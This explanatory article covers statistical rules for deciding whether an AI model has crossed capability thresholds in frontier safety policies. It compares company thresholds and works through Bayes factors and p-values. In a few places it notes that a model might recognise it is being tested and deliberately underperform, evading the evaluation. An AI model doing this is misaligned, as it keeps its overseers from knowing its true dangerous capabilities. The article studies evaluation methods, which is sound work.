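# Statistical decision rules for deciding whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold

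## What a capability threshold is, and the decision to be made

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer or regulator has decided in advance to require some action, such as stronger security around the model or tighter limits on who can use it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve company policies and describes these thresholds as the points where a specific capability would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found them in nine of the twelve policies.

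Once a capability threshold has been set, someone has to decide whether a particular model has reached it. Evaluators can't measure a model's ability directly, so they give it tasks and score its output. This produces perhaps a few dozen results, which would have been somewhat different with other tasks or other judges. A statistical decision rule is a procedure for deciding from those results whether the model has reached the threshold. Ideally, the evaluator writes the rule down before seeing any results.

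### Thresholds in force at three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for help with biological or chemical weapons, which makes their wording easiest to compare here. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective July 8, 2026) has a threshold for AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) has two levels, High and Critical. Its High level for biology, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 17, 2026) calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The one for these weapons, which also covers radiological and nuclear weapons, is based on uplift, meaning how much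 more people can do with the model than without it.

| Company | Who gets the help | Compared with what | What the help must lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | No stated baseline | Weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI (High) | Novices | Tools available in 2021 | Creation of known biological or chemical threats |
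| Google DeepMind | Low to medium resourced actors | A world without generative AI | Additional expected harm at severe scale |

These thresholds are similar, but an experiment that settles whether a model has crossed one might not settle whether it has crossed another. A trial that compares novices working with and without the model gives fairly direct evidence on OpenAI's wording. Applying Google DeepMind's wording also requires an estimate of how much harm would follow.

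The gap is wider for cyberattacks. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues class OpenAI's threshold as capability-based and Google DeepMind's as outcome-based, and point out that the same model could meet OpenAI's without meeting Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. Version 2.2 left the level undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category.

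Anthropic's threshold for automated research and development is closer to being numerical. A model meets it if it could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at costs within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Someone still has to judge whether automation's share is plausibly that large. Anthropic defines double the rate as two years' progress in one year, so if the baseline is a ninefold gain per year, the doubled rate is 81-fold, not 18-fold.

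The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open new pathways. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the associated risks, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development. Google DeepMind requires a review of the remaining risk, with a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable), before it publicly releases a model at a critical capability level. It considers a model that reaches none of its levels acceptable for further development and deployment.

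At Anthropic, crossing a threshold mostly affects which protections the company maintains and what it must publish. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to adopting alone. Anthropic does promise to delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

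OpenAI's wording may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its framework, though OpenAI still applied the existing one in September.

### Capability and risk

A capability threshold is different from a risk threshold, which sets a limit on harm itself. Anterola and colleagues write the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack as

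E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm per success. A more capable model most immediately raises P. The other two terms depend heavily on things outside the model, like how many people want to attack and how well their targets can cope.

Harm is what people care about, but it is hard to regulate directly because it is hard to estimate. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues find that none of the three terms has an observed value to anchor it. Experts can estimate the terms, but nobody can check their estimates against attacks that have never happened. A capability test is much easier to repeat than an estimate of harm.

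Risk thresholds and capability thresholds can also work together. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) discusses having regulators set risk thresholds and companies set capability thresholds, so that regulators don't have to prescribe particular safety measures. Anterola and colleagues similarly use their harm model to help decide where to set a capability threshold. Google DeepMind's definition of a capability level mixes the two because it includes "expected harm". An evaluator who applies a statistical rule to test results under that definition addresses only the part about ability.

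### Why outsiders find a crossing hard to check

An outsider who wants to check a company's verdict needs to know which tests count and what score is enough. Companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which Anterola and colleagues identify as the main obstacle. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that OpenAI's framework does not discuss the details of its capability evaluations. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold.

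The thresholds also change. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Updating a bad definition is probably better than keeping it, but verdicts from different months may then be based on different definitions.

Developers, like the public, can be unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, in which the company says of its lower weapons threshold that "it is hard to be confident" whether a model passes it.

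They also collect the results of Anthropic's expert uplift trials, which measured how much better people's laboratory protocols scored with a model's help. The uplift was 1.82 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times for Claude Opus 4.5, against a threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set beforehand. The trials were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so a reader cannot tell whether Opus 4.5's real uplift was below 2, or was above 2 and the sample happened to give a slightly low estimate.

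### Ability and score

The threshold is about the model's ability, and the score of 1.97 is only an estimate of it. One way to think of the ability is as the score the model would get on an endless supply of relevant tasks. Any real test uses a finite sample of those tasks, so the score varies with the sample.

The simplest case is a pairwise result, a judgement of which of two outputs is better. Suppose a judge compares a model's answer with an expert's answer on each of a series of tasks, without ties. The experts are the comparison group, meaning the people, tools or earlier models against which the evaluator measures the model. The model's win probability is the chance that the judge prefers its answer on a random task. The evaluator sees only wins and losses, not this probability, just as someone tossing a coin sees heads and tails but not the coin's bias.

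In a hypothetical test with ten tasks, a model with a true win probability of 0.8 will win six or fewer about 12% of the time. A model exactly as good as the experts, with a win probability of 0.5, will win eight or more about 5% of the time. So the weaker model can outscore the stronger one if each takes the test once.

Adding tasks reduces this kind of error, but it doesn't correct for a test that measures the wrong skill or a model that recognises it is being tested and underperforms. Anterola and colleagues raise the latter as a possible explanation for a later model's weaker results in the uplift trials.

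### Three verdicts and two errors

Because the score is noisy, a sensible rule needs three verdicts: crossed, not crossed and inconclusive. "Inconclusive" means the results do not support either definite verdict strongly enough.

A rule can go wrong in two ways. A false clearance is the verdict "not crossed" for a model that has crossed the threshold, and it leaves a dangerous model without the safeguards its developer promised. A false alarm is the verdict "crossed" for a model that has not, and it leads the developer to pay for safeguards or delay a release needlessly. An evaluator can avoid both errors by always answering "inconclusive", but then the test is useless to whoever has to decide what to do with the model.

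OpenAI reached two of these verdicts on its model Astra in under a month. On August 7, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in the model. By September 1, after more evaluations, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold.

### The statistics, on ten comparisons

Suppose that a developer sets its capability threshold at expert level, so a model has crossed if its win probability is above 0.5. The evaluator runs ten comparisons and the model wins eight. To keep things simple, suppose for now that only two win probabilities are possible: 0.5, in which case the model has not crossed, and 0.8, in which case it has. (This example and all its numbers are constructed.)

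The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true. There are 45 ways to arrange eight wins among ten tasks, so for a win probability p the likelihood is

45 × p^8 × (1 − p)^2

which comes to 0.302 for p = 0.8 and 0.044 for p = 0.5.

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Here it is 0.302 / 0.044, or about 6.9 in favour of 0.8. A Bayes factor of 1 would mean the data favour neither hypothesis, and one below 1 would favour 0.5.

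On its own, the Bayes factor does not give the probability that the model has crossed. For that, the evaluator also needs a prior, which is the probability of each hypothesis before seeing the data. The posterior is the probability after seeing them. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

P(crossed | data) = P(data | crossed) × P(crossed) / P(data)

The same formula holds for "not crossed". Dividing one by the other cancels P(data), the term that both share, and leaves

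posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

If the evaluator starts at even odds, the posterior odds are 6.9 to 1, a probability of about 87% that the model has crossed the threshold. A colleague who knows that the previous model did badly might start at 1 to 4, or 20%. Her posterior odds are 6.9 / 4, about 1.7 to 1, which is a probability of 63%. Both use the same Bayes factor for the ten results, and their conclusions differ only because their prior odds do. It is therefore useful to report the Bayes factor separately, so that readers can apply their own prior odds.

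The win probability could be anything from 0 to 1, not just 0.5 or 0.8. A hypothesis can therefore cover a range of values, and the Bayes factor then uses the average likelihood over that range, weighted by the prior. If every value is equally probable beforehand, the Bayes factor for "above 0.5" against "below 0.5" on the same eight wins is about 30. This is much larger than 6.9 because "below 0.5" includes many weak models that would almost never win eight out of ten. A Bayes factor therefore means little unless the evaluator states exactly which hypotheses it compares.

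Two other tools don't need a prior. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if some reference hypothesis is true. With 0.5 as the reference, the chance of eight or more wins is 56/1024, or about 0.055. By convention, many researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this result is not quite significant. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the reference hypothesis is true. In the two-value example with even prior odds, that probability is about 0.13, while the p-value is about 0.055.

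A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value at least 95% of the time if the evaluation were repeated many times. For eight wins out of ten, a standard exact method gives an interval of 0.44 to 0.97. The interval is wide because ten comparisons are very few. It includes 0.5, but most of it lies above that value.

### "Not shown to be crossed" and "shown not to be crossed"

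A non-significant result does not show that a model is below the threshold, because the test may be too small to detect a crossing. In a test with four tasks, even a model that wins all four gets a p-value of 1/16, or 0.0625, which is above the 0.05 cutoff. A developer who treated non-significance as clearance could therefore use this test to clear any model, however capable.

Ten tasks are better but leave the same problem:

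| Wins out of 10 | p-value against 0.5 | Bayes factor for 0.8 over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| 7 | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 0.055 | 6.9 |
| 9 | 0.011 | 27 |

Five, seven and eight wins are all not statistically significant, but they support different conclusions. Five wins are about nine times more probable if the model's true win probability is 0.5 than if it is 0.8, so they are real evidence that the model has not crossed the threshold. Seven wins hardly favour either value, and eight wins suggest a crossing. An evaluator who answers "not crossed" whenever the result is not significant would clear a model with a true win probability of 0.8 about 62% of the time.

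Companies do not always make clear which of these claims they need to establish before clearing a model. Google DeepMind accepts a model when its assessment "indicates" that the model reaches none of the levels, which leaves open what happens when the assessment is inconclusive. Its definition of the level for stealth and situational awareness is clearer. It includes the words "we cannot rule out", so an inconclusive result is enough for a model to reach that level.

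Whether an evaluator can show that a model has not crossed the threshold also depends on how far above it a crossed model would be. Five wins out of ten are good evidence against a win probability of 0.8. But a model with a win probability of 0.55 has also crossed the threshold of 0.5, and five wins are almost as probable at 0.55 as at 0.5 (the Bayes factor is 0.95). Ten comparisons cannot distinguish those two values. Before an evaluator can claim to have shown that a model is not above the threshold, the developer has to state a margin, the smallest distance from the threshold that matters in practice.

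## Stating the threshold as a hypothesis about evaluation results

Most capability thresholds are described in words, such as "expert-level help with virology", but a statistical rule tests a claim about a number. To turn the description into a testable hypothesis, an evaluator has to choose a quantity to measure, a population of tasks, a comparison group, a threshold value and a margin. Each of these choices can change the conclusion about whether the same model has crossed the threshold.

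### The quantity

The table gives a hypothesis for each common type of result. μ₁ is the average score of people working with the model, and μ₀ is the average score of people working without it. The ratio of 2 is the threshold Anthropic set for its expert uplift trials. The other threshold values are illustrative.

| Type of result | Quantity | The model has crossed if |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong answers | Success rate π | π > 0.6 |
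| Pairwise results against experts | Win probability θ | θ > 0.5 |
| Graded results, four grades | Share of outputs at grade 3 or above | P(grade ≥ 3) > 0.5 |
| Scores with and without the model | Difference | μ₁ − μ₀ > 30 points |
| Scores with and without the model | Ratio U | μ₁ / μ₀ > 2 |

The last two rows use the same data but can lead to different conclusions. In a constructed example, novices succeed at a hard task 2% of the time alone and 8% of the time with the model, a ratio of 4 and a difference of 6 percentage points. On an easier task, they go from 45% to 80%, a ratio of about 1.8 and a difference of 35 points. The model has crossed the ratio threshold only on the hard task and the difference threshold only on the easier one.

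*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends the ratio because it has no unit, so evaluators can compare tasks that are scored in different ways. If people can't do a task at all without the model, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a flag for the highest level of scrutiny. In a small trial, this can happen by chance. If 5% of people can do the task unaided, a control group of 20 will still have no successes about 36% of the time.

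The difference fits a threshold about additional harm, like Google DeepMind's, better than the ratio does. In the harm formula N × P × h, a model that raises the chance of success from P₀ to P₁ adds N × (P₁ − P₀) × h of expected harm.

With graded results, the average grade can hide how often a model produces the outputs that matter. If outputs are graded from 1 to 4 and only those graded 4 are dangerous, a model that gets 4 half the time and 1 otherwise produces dangerous output half the time. A model that alternates between 2 and 3 has the same average of 2.5 but never produces dangerous output.

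The evaluator also has to say how many attempts the model gets. A model with a 20% chance of succeeding in one attempt has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Success within ten attempts is probably the better measure if an attacker can recognise a working answer and keep trying until one appears.

### The tasks

A win probability is an average over tasks. Suppose a model beats experts on 70% of planning tasks and 40% of laboratory troubleshooting tasks. Its win probability is 0.55 if the two kinds are equally common, but 0.46 if planning tasks make up a fifth of the test. Whether the model has crossed the threshold therefore depends on the mix of tasks. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators define precisely what they are measuring, state what they exclude,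 and measure each component separately.

The answer format matters too. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) describe in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* how OpenAI gave its model o3 a virology test in which it chose one answer per question. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later had the models identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier format may have reached their ceiling, hiding the improvement.

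Evaluators can't ethically use the real task to test the most dangerous abilities, so they need a safer substitute. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking that performance on the substitute predicts performance on similar tasks, for example with an R² above 0.25. R² is the share of the variation in one score that another score predicts, so a substitute could pass this check and still leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained. Evaluators could then be confident about a model's result on the substitute but much less confident about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

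### The comparison group

The win probability depends on who the experts are and how hard they try. Rushed or unmotivated experts score too low, which makes the model look stronger and can cause false alarms. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of biological and chemical capabilities. If a test includes a human comparison group, the developer should disclose how many people took part, their qualifications, and the time and tools they had.

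The experts' score is also an estimate. In one of STREAM's invented examples, 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A model that scores 66% is above their average, but the experts' true average could easily be higher than 66%. The evaluator should therefore state the hypothesis as μ_M − μ_E > 0, where μ_M and μ_E are the unknown true averages for the model and the experts, instead of treating 62% as a fixed threshold.

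Comparing a model only with earlier models avoids the cost of recruiting experts, but it doesn't show how capable the model is. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro made only this comparison on its biological and chemical tests. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error of the expert scores on the other three. One of the expert scores came from a harder version of the test, so the comparison is rough.

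Uplift trials use a control group of people without the model, and the main question is which other tools that group may use. If its tools are better than OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biology allows, the trial will probably understate uplift as OpenAI defines it, which can lead to a false clearance. Vaccaro and colleagues also want results from the model working alone. If the model does as well alone as it does with a person, the person is mostly passing on its output.

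### The threshold value and the margin

Someone has to choose the threshold value unless the definition sets it, as it does for expert level, where the value is 0.5. STREAM's examples include asking a panel of biosecurity experts, who agree over several rounds that scores above 65% would be highly concerning.

The margin, δ, sets the smallest crossing the test must reliably detect. With a threshold of 0.5 and a margin of 0.1, the test needs a good chance of detecting a model whose win probability is 0.6. That chance is the test's power. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least 95% power because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. With a 5% false alarm rate for a model exactly at the threshold, 95% power requires roughly 270 pairwise results. Halving the margin to 0.05 raises this to roughly 1,100, because the number of results needed grows with 1/δ².

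This makes a wide margin tempting. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, while Anthropic's threshold was twofold. A trial just large enough to detect a fivefold uplift could easily miss a threefold one, which is well above Anthropic's threshold.

The developer also has to decide which side of the threshold the margin lies on. It could clear a model after showing that θ < 0.5 + δ, accepting that some cleared models will be slightly above expert level. A more cautious developer would require θ < 0.5 − δ and would get more inconclusive results for models just below the threshold.

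### The rival hypothesis

Testing the hypothesis θ > 0.5 also requires a competing hypothesis. The table compares three options for the earlier example of eight wins out of ten, again assuming that every value in a range is equally probable beforehand.

| Rival | In symbols | Bayes factor in favour of θ > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below | θ < 0.5 | 30 |
| Equal | θ = 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Any value (the unconstrained model) | 0 ≤ θ ≤ 1 | 1.9 |

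"Below" matches the decision most directly because "above" and "below" correspond to the two definite verdicts. "Equal" makes more sense in an uplift trial, where the model might have no effect, but it can mislead when the threshold is expert-level performance. If the model had won only two of ten comparisons with experts, the data would favour "equal" over "above" by about 7 to 1, even though the model would probably be much weaker than the experts.

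The unconstrained model includes "above", the hypothesis it is compared with. Because "above" has half of the unconstrained model's prior probability here, the Bayes factor for "above" over the unconstrained model cannot exceed 2, however many comparisons the AI model wins. An evaluator who forgot this could mistake very strong evidence for weak evidence.

The hypothesis can also be compared with "anything else". When there is only one win probability, this is effectively the same as "below". With three groups, "model above experts above novices" is one of six possible orderings, and "anything else" covers the other five, including some where novices beat experts. The data can then favour the hypothesis just because some of those other orderings are absurd.

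### Thresholds with several criteria

Some thresholds have more than one criterion. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. An evaluator can therefore show that a model has crossed the threshold by showing that it meets either criterion, but must show that it fails both to conclude that it has not crossed. If the policy required both, failing either one would be enough to clear the model.

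An evaluator can also run several tests of the same ability and combine their results. Suppose that each test has 80% power and a 5% chance of a false alarm, and that the tests err independently:

| Rule for the verdict "crossed" | Chance of detecting a crossing | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 80% | 5% |
| Both of two tests | 64% | 0.25% |
| Either of two tests | 96% | 9.75% |
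| All of five tests | 33% | Below 0.001% |
| Any of five tests | 99.97% | 23% |
| At least three of five tests | 94% | 0.12% |

Requiring every test to show a crossing reduces false alarms but misses more crossings. If the developer clears the model whenever any test fails to show a crossing, false clearances rise too. Requiring only one test to show a crossing has the opposite effects.

The last rule beats a single test on both measures, but only because five independent tests contain much more information than one. Real tests of the same model are rarely independent. For example, a model that deliberately underperforms could fail all five. If all five tests always agreed, the rule would do no better than one test.

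STREAM includes an example of a rule that raises a model's risk level when three of five criteria are met. The criteria include scoring above the human expert average on at least two benchmarks, giving novices an uplift of at least 30 percentage points, and having safeguards that testers get past at least 40% of the time. The last criterion measures the safeguards more than the model's ability, so it belongs in a rule about risk, not one about a capability threshold.

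Researchers often compensate for running many tests by requiring stronger evidence from each. The Bonferroni correction, for example, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so five tests would each use 0.01 instead of 0.05. This controls false alarms but reduces the tests' power. Vaccaro and colleagues advise against strict corrections in safety work and suggest publishing both corrected and uncorrected p-values.

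### A threshold that resists measurement

OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement is a hard case for this approach. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI defines this as either "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or a model that causes a generational improvement (such as from o1 to o3) in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, at a pace sustainable for several months.

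Critics argue that nobody can measure whether a model has crossed the Critical threshold. The second indicator looks the more promising of the two because it already contains a number. Let T₂₀₂₄ be the time that a generation of progress took in 2024, and T the time it takes with the model's help. Then the hypothesis is

T₂₀₂₄ / T ≥ 5, sustained for several months

OpenAI doesn't define a generation, "equivalent" progress or "several". Its example of a faster pace is four weeks, which implies a 2024 baseline of 20 weeks. Suppose a later generation takes five weeks. The speed-up is fourfold against that baseline, but 5.6-fold if the evaluator decides that equivalent progress took 28 weeks. Whether the threshold has been crossed therefore depends on how the evaluator judges past progress, which more testing can't settle.

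Six months would also produce very little data, only six or seven observations at four weeks per generation. The evaluator would still need to know how much of the speed-up came from the model and how much from extra computing power or staff, with no comparison group to show how fast OpenAI would have progressed without the model. By the end of those six months, the company would have made as much progress as in two and a half years at the 2024 rate. Critics reasonably object that this is too late for a warning.

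The critics are right that OpenAI's published wording can't be tested as it stands, but the first indicator is easier to make testable. An evaluator could have judges compare the agent's research with that of human scientists and test whether θ > 0.5. OpenAI would have to say which research tasks count and whether "superhuman" means better than a typical scientist or better than the best.

One proposed replacement uses METR's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Under this proposal, OpenAI would halt development when the horizon passed two months. This threshold has a clear quantity and value, but evaluators can't yet test it. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, and METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

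OpenAI's framework partly addresses the critics' objections. The company tracks a category only if it can build or adopt evaluations that closely follow the potential for severe harm, so it evidently considers self-improvement measurable. Reed and colleagues also note that OpenAI uses predetermined "indicative thresholds" internally, so the missing numbers may exist, but outsiders can't use them to check a verdict.

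According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI wrote in September that "Fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today". This doesn't settle whether a model has crossed the threshold, because the threshold concerns what a model can do, and a capable model might not be used that way.

### What to fix and publish before testing

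Evaluators who make these choices after seeing the results can pick the ones that give a convenient verdict, even without meaning to. Two STREAM criteria address this. Under the first, a developer should state which scores would indicate that a capability is present or absent, and whether it chose those scores before the test. Under the second, it should state what evidence would have changed its conclusion, and whether it registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

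In one of STREAM's examples, a score below 60% is strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting ability, while a higher score is only minor evidence for it and means further testing is needed. On its own, this test can support "not crossed" or "inconclusive", but not "crossed". The example still needs a statistical rule, because on a 48-question test, a model with a true success rate of 65% would score below 60% about one time in five.

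Reed and colleagues checked STREAM's 23 criteria against three developers' reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixteen criteria were met in part or in full by at least one report. No report met any of the other seven, which include stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but Reed and colleagues wanted a direct statement of how the results would combine into a higher or lower capability level. Later reports may be better.

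STREAM covers only reporting, so a badly designed test can satisfy it. Developers also need to set fixed conditions for the test. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes how Anthropic switched between averaging 5 and 10 trials on a science benchmark, and how OpenAI went from taking a majority vote over 64 answers per question to 8 on a mathematics benchmark. Averaging over fewer trials only makes the estimate noisier, but changing the number of votes changes what is being estimated, because a majority of 64 answers may be right more often than a majority of 8.

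A constructed registration for an expert-level threshold might look like this:

| Choice | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Win probability θ, one attempt per task, no ties |
| Tasks | 270 laboratory troubleshooting problems, drawn at random from a larger private set |
| Comparison group | 30 virologists with doctorates, two hours per task, web search but no AI tools |
| Threshold and margin | 0.5 and 0.1 |
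| Hypotheses | θ > 0.5 against θ < 0.5 |
| Combination with other tests | None; this test alone determines the verdict |
| Model | Exact version, safeguards switched off, listed tools |

The evaluator would add the evidence cut-offs and the stopping rule to the registration. Some of the registered details could help an attacker, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes hold the registrations confidentially and review the methods before data collection begins.

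Reed and colleagues don't think a registration has to be binding, because evaluation is a young science and developers may learn something that changes how they should interpret a result. STREAM likewise allows a developer to change its interpretation if it discloses the change. An outsider can then compare the verdict under the original rule with the one the developer announced.

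## The order-constrained Bayes factor for pairwise results

An evaluator who has registered the hypotheses θ > 0.5 and θ < 0.5 can calculate a Bayes factor from the wins and losses. Both hypotheses are order constraints, meaning that they concern only which side is better, not by how much. So the evaluator needs only the probability of each constraint before and after seeing the results.

### Deriving the test

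In the unconstrained model, the evaluator starts with a prior for θ that covers every value from 0 to 1. The prior density is p(θ), and the likelihood at a given θ is L(θ). The prior share of "above" is P(θ > 0.5), the prior probability that θ is above 0.5. The posterior share is P(θ > 0.5 | data).

The hypothesis "above" needs a prior of its own. The natural choice is to keep the part of p(θ) above 0.5 and throw away the rest. What remains adds up to less than 1, so the evaluator divides it by the prior share:

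p(θ | above) = p(θ) / P(θ > 0.5), for θ > 0.5

The probability of the data under "above" is the average likelihood with these weights:

P(data | above) = ∫ L(θ) p(θ) dθ / P(θ > 0.5), integrating from 0.5 to 1

The integral is the probability that θ is above 0.5 and the data come out as they did. It therefore equals P(θ > 0.5 | data) × P(data), where P(data) is the average likelihood in the unconstrained model. Substituting this and dividing by P(data) gives the Bayes factor for "above" over the unconstrained model:

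P(data | above) / P(data) = P(θ > 0.5 | data) / P(θ > 0.5)

This is the posterior share divided by the prior share. The same formula holds for "below", and dividing the first by the second cancels P(data):

Bayes factor for "above" over "below" = posterior odds / prior odds

Klugkist, Hoijtink and colleagues developed this method in psychology, where a theory often predicts which group will score higher without predicting the size of the difference. *Testing Order Constraints* (Heck, Wagenmakers and Morey, 2014) and *Objective Bayesian Comparison of Order-Constrained Models in Contingency Tables* (Paroli and Consonni, 2018) both credit a 2007 article by Klugkist and Hoijtink for the ratio of shares. Statisticians usually call the unconstrained model the "encompassing" model.

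When the integrals are too hard to solve, the evaluator can still use this method by drawing thousands of random values from the prior and from the posterior, then counting how many from each satisfy the constraint.

### A worked example with 26 wins out of 40

Suppose that a model wins 26 of 40 blind comparisons with experts, without ties. (This example is constructed.) The evaluator uses a flat prior, under which every win probability is equally probable beforehand. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend this prior as one option for small evaluations, partly because the posterior has a simple formula. Here its density is proportional to

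θ^26 × (1 − θ)^14

This is a Beta(27, 15) distribution, and any statistics package can calculate how much of it lies above 0.5.

| Hypothesis | Prior share | Posterior share | Posterior share / prior share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9702 | 1.94 |
| Below 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0298 | 0.0596 |

The Bayes factor for "above" over "below" is 1.94 / 0.0596, or about 33. An evaluator who starts at even odds should now be 97% confident that the model has crossed the threshold.

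The prior odds are 1 here, so the Bayes factor equals the posterior odds. At other thresholds the two differ. If the threshold were a win probability of 0.6, the flat prior would put a probability of only 0.4 above it, for prior odds of 0.67. The posterior probability above 0.6 is 0.725, for posterior odds of 2.6, so the Bayes factor is 2.6 / 0.67, or about 4.0. Reporting the posterior odds as the Bayes factor would then understate the evidence for a crossing.

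### Why the same data look strong in one test and weak in another

Testing "above 0.5" against "exactly 0.5" gives a Bayes factor of only about 2.2 for the same 26 wins. A common scale, which *Reviving Reflection-in-Action* (2026) reproduces, labels a Bayes factor of 33 "very strong" evidence and one of 2.2 "anecdotal".

The difference comes from how well each rival predicts 26 wins. The average probability of exactly 26 wins is 4.73% under "above", 2.11% under "exactly 0.5" and 0.145% under "below". The probability under "below" is so low because four fifths of its prior is on win probabilities under 0.4, which would almost never produce 26 wins. If the evaluator knew that a model below the threshold would have a win probability between 0.4 and 0.5, the Bayes factor for "above" over "below" would be 6.7 instead of 33.

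Paroli and Consonni's method gets the same result by multiplying two Bayes factors. To compare a constraint with an exact value, it multiplies the Bayes factor for the constraint over the unconstrained model by the Bayes factor for the unconstrained model over the exact value. With 26 wins, these are 1.94 and 1.16, and their product is 2.2.

The two tests can even point in opposite directions:

| Wins out of 40 | "Above" over "below" | "Above" over "exactly 0.5" |
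|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.031 | 0.069 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 23 | 4.7 | 0.50 |
| 26 | 33 | 2.2 |
| 29 | 460 | 23 |

With 23 wins, the data favour "above" over "below" by nearly 5 to 1, but they favour "exactly 0.5" over "above" by 2 to 1. For a threshold decision, the evaluator should compare "above" with "below", because hardly any real model will have a win probability of exactly 0.5, and the developer would have no reason to treat such a model differently from one at 0.499.

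The smaller Bayes factor is still a useful warning that the data are much stronger evidence against models far below expert level than against models just below it. A model almost exactly at the threshold could plausibly have won 26 times.

"Exactly 0.5" makes more sense when there is a reason to expect pure chance. In a Turing test, judges who can't tell a machine from a person should be right half the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) found that judges in Finland identified a language model correctly 17 times and incorrectly 16 times, with three undecided. The judges did not do significantly better than chance, and the model passed. With a flat prior, the 33 definite answers favour "exactly 0.5" over the unconstrained model by about 4.6 to 1. They provide almost no evidence about direction, with a Bayes factor of 1.3 for "above" over "below". The non-significant result alone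 could not have provided this support for chance, as *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) also points out.

### The limit on evidence against the unconstrained model

Because a posterior share can't exceed 1, the Bayes factor for a constraint over the unconstrained model can't exceed 1 divided by the prior share. With a flat prior, that limit is 2 for the constraint "above 0.5". Even if the AI model won all 40 comparisons, this Bayes factor would be just under 2, while the Bayes factor for "above" over "below" would be about 2 trillion. An evaluator who required a Bayes factor of 3 over the unconstrained model could never reach the verdict "crossed".

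If a software package reports only B, the Bayes factor over the unconstrained model, the evaluator can convert it. With a prior share of z,

Bayes factor over the opposite constraint = (1 − z) × B / (1 − z × B)

The conversion needs an unrounded B. Rounding 1.9404 to 1.94 gives about 32, but rounding it to 1.9 gives 19.

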